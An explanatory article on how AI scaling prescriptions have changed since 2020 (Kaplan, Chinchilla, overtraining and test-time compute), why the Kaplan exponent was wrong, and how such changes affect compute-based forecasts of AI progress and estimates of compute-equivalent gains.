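# Forecasting AI progress when the field's scaling prescription suddenly changes

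## What a scaling prescription is and how forecasts use it

A scaling prescription is advice on how to divide computing power when building an AI model. It covers how large to make the model, how much text to train it on and, in recent years, how much computation to let it do each time someone uses it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, have followed such advice since 2020, and the advice has changed sharply more than once. These changes matter to forecasters of AI progress because many of their forecasts start from computing power. A forecaster who predicts that developers will have a hundred times more computing power in a few years still has to assume how they will use it.

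A language model consists of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, and their count, N, is the usual measure of its size. During training, a computer runs text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions of what comes next. The text is split into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and D is the number of tokens in the training run. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 1.4 tokens per word in its web text, so a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. The model's *loss* is its error in predicting the next token.

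Computing work is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication or addition. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Training compute, C, is therefore about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs.

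*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper known as Chinchilla after its model, checked this shortcut against an operation-by-operation count. The two agreed to within 10% for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. For Gopher, an earlier and much larger DeepMind model, the detailed count was about a quarter higher than 6ND, which is still a small error when compute budgets grow by factors of ten.

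### The law and the advice drawn from it

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, recorded the loss of each, and fitted a formula to the results:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

A formula like this is called a *scaling law*. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word can't always be guessed. The other two terms are the loss added by using a finite model and finite training data. One can picture the law as a surface over a map, with model size increasing to the east, tokens increasing to the north, and loss as the height.

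To derive a prescription from this surface, a developer needs a goal and a limit. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted the lowest loss for a given training compute C. This limits the choice to the line 6ND = C, where doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens. The lowest loss on that line is at the point where 1% more parameters would reduce loss by as much as 1% more tokens. An allocation at that point is *compute-optimal*. Solving for that point at every budget gives the prescription that N should grow roughly as C^0.46 and D as C^0.54. Two other methods in the same paper put both exponents within about a hundredth of 0.5. The resulting rule of thumb is twenty tokens per parameter.

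Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was far too large for its supply of text. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, including penalties of 0.05 for limited size and 0.25 for limited data. Chinchilla used roughly the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a loss of 1.94, and it beat Gopher on the great majority of tasks in DeepMind's tests.

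Now keep the formula and change the goal. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, took over Hoffmann's coefficients unaltered but looked for the cheapest way to reach a given loss once the cost of serving users counts as well, and the answer moved to smaller models and more tokens. Meta's Llama 3 8B is an example of where this leads. With 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, it took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, somewhat more than Chinchilla, and Hoffmann's formula gives it a slightly worse loss, 1.95. By the 2022 standard that is a bad buy. But the model is about a ninth of Chinchilla's size, so each token it processes for a user costs about a ninth as much. Training past the compute-optimal point in this way is *overtraining*. (The 1.95 is probably flattering. Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters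 overrate the extra tokens at extreme ones.)

The surface can also change while the goal stays fixed. *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula in which the effects of size and data depend on each other instead of adding up. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, which means a model of about 290 to 410 billion parameters. A formula of Hoffmann's shape gives about 380 tokens per parameter and a model of about 94 billion. The budget is ten times beyond the data used for the fits, so both results are extrapolations. The compute-optimal prescription therefore remains unsettled in 2026, even for its original goal.

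### How the advice has changed since 2020

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first widely followed prescription in January 2020. It said that N should grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times the data. Developers then built larger and larger models but kept the training data at around 300 billion tokens. In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues published a new prescription, in which ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the model size and 3.2 times the data. It had the same goal but corrected an error in the 2020 prescription, which arose in part from how the earlier experiments had handled training runs of different lengths.

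Over 2023 and 2024, developers with many users began to consider the cost of running a model as well as training it. Meta trained its first 7-billion-parameter Llama on one trillion tokens, Llama 2 on two trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and from the start it cited the lower cost of running small models. These developers had a different goal from Hoffmann's, which is enough to explain why they departed from the Chinchilla paper, even if the paper had no errors.

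Then, from late 2024, developers began using compute in a new way, to have models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 was the first of these reasoning models. Extra computing at the time of use, or *test-time compute*, gets better answers from the same model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report, shows that on reasoning tasks the much smaller of its two models, Flash, gets results comparable to those of the large one, Pro, when Flash has a larger thinking budget. A prescription that covers only N and D doesn't account for this trade-off between model size and test-time compute.

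The table shows these changes across six models. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments. The ratios and compute are calculated from N and D.

| Model | Year | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | 6ND, in FLOP | Source for N and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
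| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | van Duijn and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 14.8 trillion | 22 (400 active) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | *Buy versus Build an LLM* |
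| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 (about 670 active) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | *DeepSeek-V4* |

Gopher, Chinchilla and Llama 3 8B took similar amounts of training compute, and their ratios differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

Both DeepSeek models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token through only a small part of the network, so N can mean either total parameters or the parameters active for each token. The last two 6ND entries use active parameters because those determine the amount of computation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters almost exactly matches the Chinchilla rule if N is total parameters, but is more than thirty times higher if N is active parameters. The rule comes from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, so it does not specify which count to use here.

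D is also slightly imprecise, because companies split text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, estimates that the same volume of text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers it compares. A difference of a fifth between two models' token counts is therefore weak evidence that one was trained on more text.

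### From money to a date

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster multiplies the growth in developers' spending by the growth in FLOP per dollar and the growth in the length of training runs, which gives the growth in physical compute. Multiplying that by the rate at which better methods get more out of each FLOP gives the growth in *effective compute*. The forecaster then estimates how much effective compute a capability requires and projects the year in which that much will be available.

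The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, which based its compute requirement largely on estimates of the computation in a human brain and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for AI of human-level generality. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the growth rates assumed in that report and in Tom Davidson's 2023 update with later figures from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, roughly 3.6 from physical compute times 3.0 from efficiency. Most of the error was in efficiency, which was forecast to grow 30% a year and later estimated to have grown 200%. Such errors compound, so a target a million times above the present level is almost eleven years away at 3.6-fold a year but less than six at 10.7-fold.

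Newer forecasts keep the chain but change its last links. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) derives the requirement from a trend in the time horizon instead of from the brain. The time horizon, a measure by the research organisation METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes the link from compute to time horizon as Y = F(AC), where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency multiplier and F is some smooth function. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) stops at physical compute. It uses investment to project the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP, about 10 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, and does not give a date for any capability.

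A forecast uses a prescription explicitly when it has to turn compute into N and D, which it must do to predict model sizes or the demand for training text. It also needs a prescription to turn a model's size into a compute requirement. Suppose a forecaster thinks some capability needs a trillion parameters. Training such a model on 300 billion tokens, the customary number in 2020, takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues would train it on 21.2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about seventy times as much.

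The prescription also affects forecasts in less obvious ways. Forecasters estimate A from past gains in efficiency, and a corrected prescription is one of those gains, since it gives a lower loss for the same FLOP. When they extrapolate the past rate, they assume, usually without saying so, that more corrections will follow. F contains a similar assumption because it is based on models that developers built to some prescription. When developers begin to overtrain, each FLOP of training yields slightly less capability than before. In return, the models cost less to run, but Y = F(AC) leaves out that saving. The equation also has no term for test-time compute, so if longer reasoning raises Y, the gain can only appear as a jump in A.

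A change in the scaling prescription matters more to a short-range forecast than to a long-range one. Astral Codex Ten sees a kink in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when test-time compute arrived, but judges it too small to explain much of Cotra's error, in a forecast that spanned twelve orders of magnitude. That judgment is fair over that range. Over three years, though, effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year rises by only about three orders of magnitude, and an error of a factor of seventy would account for more than half of them.

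## How the 2020 prescription went wrong, and how to check the next one

The factor of seventy comes from a disagreement over one exponent, which sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues put it at 0.73 and Hoffmann and colleagues at about 0.5. Both teams fitted smooth curves to many training runs, and both sets of curves looked good. Researchers didn't work out why the results differed until 2024, two years after the new advice came out.

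### Deriving the best split

Hoffmann's loss formula has the general form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fit supplies the five constants, and the last two terms are the penalties for limited size and limited data. Since C = 6ND, a developer with budget C who picks a model size N can afford D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting that into the formula leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

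A larger N shrinks the size penalty and raises the data penalty. The lowest loss is where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N and D gives

N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The exponent on N has β in the numerator because a small β means that the data penalty falls slowly. D then has to grow faster, which leaves less of the budget for N. If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. Hoffmann's published values, 0.339 for α and 0.285 for β, make the exponent on N 0.46. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, they give a model of about 40 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens.

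Small differences in the exponent compound as compute grows. Suppose two developers start with the same model and each gets ten times the compute. The one who follows Kaplan makes the model 5.4 times larger (10^0.73), and the one who follows Hoffmann makes it 3.2 times larger (10^0.5), so their new models differ in size by a factor of only 1.7. After three tenfold increases, the first developer uses 155 times the original parameters and 6.5 times the original tokens, while the second uses 32 times as many of each.

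### Where 0.73 came from

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on web text. Most runs were set to last 250,000 updates of about half a million tokens each, or 131 billion tokens per run. The team recorded the loss throughout each run and found which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute, rather than training a separate model for every compute budget. Before any correction, the results implied that model size N should grow with compute C as C^0.88. The team knew that half a million tokens per update was wasteful for small runs, and correcting for this lowered the exponent to 0.73. A second derivation, from a fitted formula for loss in terms of model size and number of updates, gave 0.71.

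In their paper, they also estimated that the data had to grow as about C^0.54 to keep overfitting (learning the quirks of a limited text sample) under control, but their prescription had it growing only as C^0.27. At some compute budget, the predicted loss would therefore be lower than so little text could support. They put this budget at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and warned that the laws must break down at or before that point. GPT-3 came within a factor of three of that budget later the same year, and Gopher within a factor of 1.5.

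### Where 0.5 came from

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways:

- They trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, each for four different lengths of run, and picked the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. This gave 0.50.
- They fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. Loss plotted against size makes a valley, and a parabola fitted to the valley locates its lowest point. This gave 0.49.
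- They fitted the formula above to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

Hoffmann's team then tested Kaplan's prescription against their own. For 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's prescription gives 4.68 billion parameters and Hoffmann's first method gives 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and proportions, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

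The test at Gopher's budget was far larger, but it did not isolate the effect of the split between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on 58 of 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench. But DeepMind had also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates, and had kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, those changes alone gave a clear improvement, so some of Chinchilla's lead did not come from the split. The small trial at 10²¹ FLOP is better evidence on the split, although it is weaker evidence about large models.

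### What had gone wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and a model does best if the rate reaches its low point just as training ends. Kaplan's runs followed a schedule meant for 131 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens, the learning rate was still near its peak, so the loss recorded there was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop at that point. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split.

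The learning-rate explanation remained standard, and the October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still gives a version of it, attributing the error to Kaplan's use of early readings from unfinished runs. But the learning-rate explanation failed direct tests in two papers from June 2024.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters.

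Pearce and Song assumed that Hoffmann's formula was true and rewrote it in terms of non-embedding parameters. They then simulated training curves for 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a power law to the results. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's published constants and 0.78 with a corrected set. So if Hoffmann's law holds, a researcher who counts parameters as Kaplan did and uses models that small should get an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73. Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Switching from Kaplan's learning-rate schedule to Hoffmann's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, but it should have fallen if Hoffmann's explanation were right.

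Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They imitated Kaplan's setup with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then fixed one thing at a time. The whole study took over 900 training runs. The table gives their exponent for N on two web-text datasets. Its last column gives the range of the best ratio of tokens to parameters across their compute budgets.

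| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

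The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and it uses compute on every token processed. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% in the largest models and about 90% in the smallest. *Warmup* is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size, which for many small models was about as long as the whole run should have been. The final correction was to the batch size (the number of tokens per update), the learning rate and one other optimiser setting. With Kaplan's batch size, a small model at its best split got only a few hundred updates.

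All of these mistakes distorted the results most at small compute budgets. Some made small models appear to use less compute than they did, and others meant that small models needed extra tokens to get through the warmup and make enough updates. Both kinds made the estimated best model size too low at small budgets. The estimates at larger budgets were closer to the truth, so the line fitted through all the estimates was too steep, and extending it led to models that were too large.

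Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the setup that agreed with Hoffmann's result used no decay at all. Decay does lower the loss considerably, as Hoffmann and colleagues had said, but it has little effect on the best split.

Pearce and Song and Porian's team agree that the counting error was the largest mistake, but they disagree on how much it explains. Pearce and Song can get from an exponent of 0.5 to 0.73 with only the counting error and the small scale. In the runs by Porian and colleagues, counting the last layer closes a little under half of the gap. Part of the reason for the difference is that Porian's team started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, before the batch-size correction, so they had more to explain. Their breakdown is the better guide to how much each mistake mattered, because they trained models up to about 200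 times larger than Pearce and Song's and changed one thing at a time.

The imitation of Kaplan's setup fit a straight line at least as well as the fully repaired setup did, which is the most worrying result for anyone who judges a scaling law by its graph. The imitation's R², where 1 is a perfect fit, was 0.998 on one dataset and 0.999 on the other, compared with 0.998 and 0.997 for the repaired setup.

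### Errors in the correction

Hoffmann's third estimate, 0.46, was also wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the data from the original paper's plots and refitted the same formula. They could not reproduce the published constants, which fitted the recovered data poorly. The original fitting procedure had stopped before it reached the best fit, and rounding the published constants added further bias. Hoffmann and colleagues also gave far too narrow a range for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch estimated that a range that narrow would take more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had a little over 400.

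The new fit has an α of 0.348 and a β of 0.366, which makes the exponent on N 0.51, in line with the other two methods. The exponent shifts only slightly, but the new constants change the recommendations considerably. At Gopher's budget, the new fit gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly the model that DeepMind built, whereas the published fit gave 40 billion and 2.4 trillion. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the published constants give about 420 billion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, while the corrected ones give about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. A forecaster using the published formula would therefore have overestimated demand for training text by a factor of 2.4. Other researchers repeated the error, including Sardana and colleagues, who used the published constants to calculate serving costs.

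A correction to the constants still leaves the formula itself open to doubt. *Skaling*, the August 2026 paper from Meta, replaces it with

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. When k is below 1, extra tokens lower the loss more in a large model than in a small one, which Hoffmann's formula rules out. On the paper's two main sets of training runs, the fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45. Hoffmann's formula fit well at moderate ratios of tokens to model size, but its errors followed a regular pattern and grew to several percent at very high or very low ratios. The Meta team then used both formulas to predict the loss of runs larger than any in the fit. On their own runs, the average error was 5.2% with Hoffmann's formula and 0.7% with theirs. On the other set, Farseer, it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On Hoffmann's original data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas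 were about equally accurate.

Raising the bracket to a power does not move its minimum, so the derivation above still holds, and the prescription changes only because the fitted values of A, B, α and β differ. On the Farseer runs, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows as C^0.03 under Hoffmann's form and falls as C^-0.11 under the new one. The paper's main text gives a 100-fold discrepancy at frontier scale, but its worked extrapolation, to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, shows a gap of somewhat more than tenfold. At those growth rates, a 100-fold gap would take at least another four orders of magnitude of compute, so the tenfold figure is the one to use. Even its direction is uncertain, because on Meta's own runs the best ratio under the new formula rises with compute.

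The exponent near 0.5 has otherwise held up well. Porian's experiments, Pearce and Song's analysis and Epoch's refit all support it, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice holds under a range of changes to the analysis. Twenty tokens per parameter is a sound estimate for dense models up to roughly Chinchilla's budget. At budgets a hundred times larger, it could be wrong by a factor of ten, and reanalysing the 2022 runs won't show how accurate it is there.

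### Why the error lasted two years

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments could have been run before 2022. Cleo Nardo, who writes on AI safety, has suggested that a mistaken prescription can last because it discourages the experiments that would expose it. A developer who believed the 2020 advice would put extra compute into parameters. Using Gopher's compute to train a model a quarter of its size would have looked like a waste of several months on thousands of chips. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the period, which range from 137 to 530 billion parameters, a factor of almost four. Their training data ranges from 168 to 300 billion tokens, a factor of less than two, so no analysis of those five models could have shown the effect of training on five times as much text.

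Among the models that developers did build, larger ones generally did better. This seemed to confirm the advice, but Hoffmann's formula predicts the same pattern. It gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.99 for the larger Gopher, which was trained on the same number of tokens. Telling the two prescriptions apart required training a smaller model on more tokens with the same compute.

Moderate errors in model size are also hard to notice because they add little compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs only 20% more compute to reach the same loss.

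The same thing could happen now. According to *Skaling*, developers of frontier models typically settle on one ratio of tokens to parameters and scale up along it. A simple curve fitted to runs at a single ratio predicts larger runs at that ratio well, with an average error of 0.8% near the optimum on the Farseer data, but it can't show whether another ratio would be better. A developer can therefore predict its own losses accurately while following a poor prescription.

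A developer could have discovered the problem with the 2020 prescription through small experiments, without risking a full-size run. The largest compute budget in Hoffmann's second method was about 1/190 of Gopher's. When a prescription has been in use for a while, a forecaster should find out whether anyone has recently tried models that depart widely from it.

### Checks on a new prescription

**Range of the fit.** One check is to compare the largest model in the fit with the models the advice is for. Kaplan's largest had 1.5 billion parameters, so GPT-3 was 117 times as large and Gopher 187 times. The fit spanned six orders of magnitude in size, but most of that span lay below 100 million parameters, where the counting and warmup errors were worst. It also helps to refit the law without its smallest models and see whether the exponent changes. Hoffmann and colleagues did something similar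 when they fitted the lower, middle and upper thirds of their results separately. The three lines differed in a way that suggested the best models at large budgets were even smaller than the full fit predicted.

**Tuning at each scale.** Readers can check whether the researchers set the learning rate, batch size and warmup separately for each model size and length of run. Kaplan and colleagues disclosed in an appendix that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. The Meta team set the learning rate and batch size by formula for every run, but still caution that a badly tuned set of runs can shift the apparent best ratio. If a paper uses the same settings throughout, its exponent deserves little trust, even if the results fall on a straight line.

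**Agreement between methods.** Kaplan's two derivations gave similar results, 0.73 and 0.71, but both used the same flawed runs, so their agreement was weak evidence. Disagreement is more informative. In Hoffmann's paper, the range was 0.488 to 0.502 for the first method and 0.454 to 0.455 for the third. These ranges don't overlap, so any reader could have seen in 2022 that at least one of them was wrong. The second method may also have problems. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabola fits.

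Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their second method on two other datasets and got exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code. This suggests that the result does not depend much on the dataset, but it could still depend on habits the team brings to all its experiments. Replication by another team with its own code is stronger evidence. Porian and colleagues published their data and code, which makes their work much easier to check than a law that others have to reconstruct from plots.

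An error in a scaling law's exponent matters more the further the law is extrapolated. If a law is exactly right at the largest budget in the fit but its exponent for model size N is off by δ, then at a budget n powers of ten higher, the recommended model size will be off by a factor of 10^(δn) and the ratio of tokens to parameters by 10^(2δn). Hoffmann's second method gave a range of 0.462 to 0.534 for the exponent, a width of 0.072. The top of that fit, 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, is about 4.5 powers of ten below 10²⁶ FLOP, so at 10²⁶ the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 2.1 in model size and 4.5 in tokens per parameter. With a central estimate of 20 tokens per parameter, a forecaster would have to allow for about 9 to 42, before adding any doubt about the formula itself.

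## Measuring how much compute a new prescription saves

The compute saved by a new prescription is usually measured by its *compute-equivalent gain*, which is the compute needed to reach a given performance with the old method divided by the compute needed with the new one. If reaching some loss takes 10²⁴ FLOP under the old prescription and half that under the new one, the gain is 2.

The compute a new prescription saves depends on the developer's compute budget, although people often quote the gain as a single number. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's prescriptions lead to almost the same model at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so switching at that budget saves almost no compute. The prescriptions differ more at larger budgets, and the saving is larger too.

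### The case of PaLM

Google released PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, in April 2022. According to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), Google probably trained it before Hoffmann's advice existed. The paper's figure of 1.44 training tokens per parameter implies about 780 billion tokens, so training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Hoffmann's formula, with the exponents α and β rounded to 0.34 and 0.28, gives a loss of 1.92 for PaLM. Of that, 1.69 is the floor, 0.042 is the penalty for limited size and 0.192 is the penalty for limited data. A model with the same loss must have penalties that also add up to 0.234. Compute is lowest when α times the size penalty equals β times the data penalty, which makes the size penalty 0.106 and the data penalty 0.128. Solving the size term for N and the data term for D gives a model of 35 billion parameters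 trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it takes 7.0 × 10²³ FLOP, and PaLM took 3.6 times as much, so the gain is 3.6.

Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, did a similar calculation and got a fourfold saving, which meant Google had wasted about $9 million of a $12 million training run. But Nardo put PaLM's training data at 585 billion tokens, which is probably a count of words, since it is exactly three quarters of PaLM's 780 billion tokens.

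Forecasters have to use the same formula to predict loss under the old split and the new one. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's predictions aren't directly comparable, because the two teams measured loss on different text and only Hoffmann's formula has a minimum loss, which is 1.69. Kaplan's formula, in the form Nardo gives, predicts a loss of about 1.57 for the model that Kaplan's own advice recommends at PaLM's compute. Comparing that figure with Hoffmann's predictions would wrongly suggest that the new prescription can never match the old one.

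### Why the answer is so sensitive

The PaLM calculation has a general form. Suppose a model is r times larger than the best size for its compute, and therefore sees 1/r of the best number of tokens. Its penalties add up to q times the lowest total possible at that compute, where

q = (βr^(−α) + αr^β) / (α + β)

If the developer always uses the best split, the total penalty falls as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β). So

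compute-equivalent gain = q^(1/γ)

For PaLM, r is 8.6, q is 1.22 and 1/γ is 6.5. The exponent 1/γ is large because loss falls slowly with compute, so a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted saving. The best split of PaLM's compute would have lowered its loss only from 1.92 to 1.88, but that improvement is equivalent to a factor of 3.6 in compute.

The table repeats the calculation with three sets of coefficients.

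| Coefficients | Best size for PaLM's compute | PaLM too large by | Cheapest model with PaLM's loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, exponents 0.34 and 0.28 | 63 billion | 8.6 times | 35 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens | 3.6 |
| Hoffmann, exponents 0.339 and 0.285 | 80 billion | 6.7 times | 50 billion parameters, 3.0 trillion tokens | 2.8 |
| Epoch's refit | 154 billion | 3.5 times | 117 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens | 1.7 |

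Just keeping the third decimal place of the exponents lowers the gain from 3.6 to 2.8. Epoch's refit lowers it to 1.7, mainly because it recommends larger models, so PaLM looks less oversized. The refit describes Hoffmann's data better than the published constants do, which makes 1.7 the best of the three estimates. It still inherits all the doubts about the formula's shape at large budgets. (The equation for the gain also holds for the newer formula in *Skaling*, with that formula's own constants.)

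Moderate errors in model size waste little compute, so a new prescription saves a lot only at budgets where the old one was badly wrong. Researchers also have the fewest experiments for checking the savings at those budgets.

### Two published estimates

Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from Hoffmann's prescription at 1.75-fold for models on the scale of GPT-2 and fourfold on the scale of PaLM. Epoch AI, where several of them worked, describes the change as worth 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. This conversion uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute required for a given loss halves about every eight months, so a twofold gain is worth eight months and a fourfold gain 16. At the same rate, the 1.7-fold gain for PaLM is worth about six months. Converting the factor to months adds the uncertainty in the halving time but no new information, so a forecaster is better off working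 with the factor.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) assumes that Hoffmann's law is true and that developers had been splitting their compute exactly as Kaplan advised. The November 2026 revision gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. It calls this amount of compute the frontier budget of 2023, but the figure comes from a trend through many notable models, and PaLM had already used almost 200 times as much. The same method gives no gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.8-fold at 10²¹, 7.3-fold at 10²³ and about 26-fold at PaLM's compute.

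The 26-fold and 3.6-fold figures use the same rounded coefficients and the same budget, but different baselines. The 26-fold figure is the saving compared with following Kaplan's formula exactly, which at PaLM's budget gives a model of at least 1.5 trillion parameters. The 3.6-fold figure is the saving compared with the model Google actually built, which had 540 billion.

### What developers had actually been doing

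Nardo concluded that developers had followed neither Kaplan's prescription nor Hoffmann's. The evidence came from a public dataset of language models from January 2018 to August 2022, of which 45 had figures for both parameters (N) and training tokens (D). N grew about threefold a year and D about 2.3-fold. At those rates, N grew roughly as C^0.57, where C is training compute. That exponent lies between Kaplan's 0.73 and the 0.46 of Hoffmann's formula.

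Ho and colleagues, in contrast, describe practice at the time as close to Kaplan's advice, because GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM had 1.44. Those ratios are low, but Kaplan's formula would have given PaLM about 0.2, so Nardo's description is more accurate.

This makes the historical gain much smaller than the theoretical one. A model on Nardo's trend lines in April 2022 would have about 51 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens. With Hoffmann's rounded coefficients, switching that model to the best split saves a factor of 1.7, and with Epoch's refit only 1.2. If its developer had followed Kaplan's formula with the same compute, the rounded coefficients would put the saving at 3.9. (If Nardo's dataset counts words for other models as it seems to for PaLM, the real savings were slightly smaller still.)

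The size of a prescription change depends on what developers were doing before it, so a forecaster should look that up instead of assuming they followed the old prescription.

### Gains that grow with compute

Some improvements save the same share of compute at every budget, while for *scale-dependent* improvements that share changes with the budget. Hoffmann's prescription is scale-dependent because the model sizes Kaplan recommends become more excessive as budgets rise.

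Because the gain grows with scale, a single discovery can look like years of steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute budgets of leading models grow 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer gets from 1.3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP in about 17 months, and the gain relative to Kaplan's advice rises from 3.7 to 7.3. A forecaster who uses Kaplan-style models as the reference would record efficiency growth of about 60% a year without any new discovery, but would record no growth if the reference were models that already follow Hoffmann.

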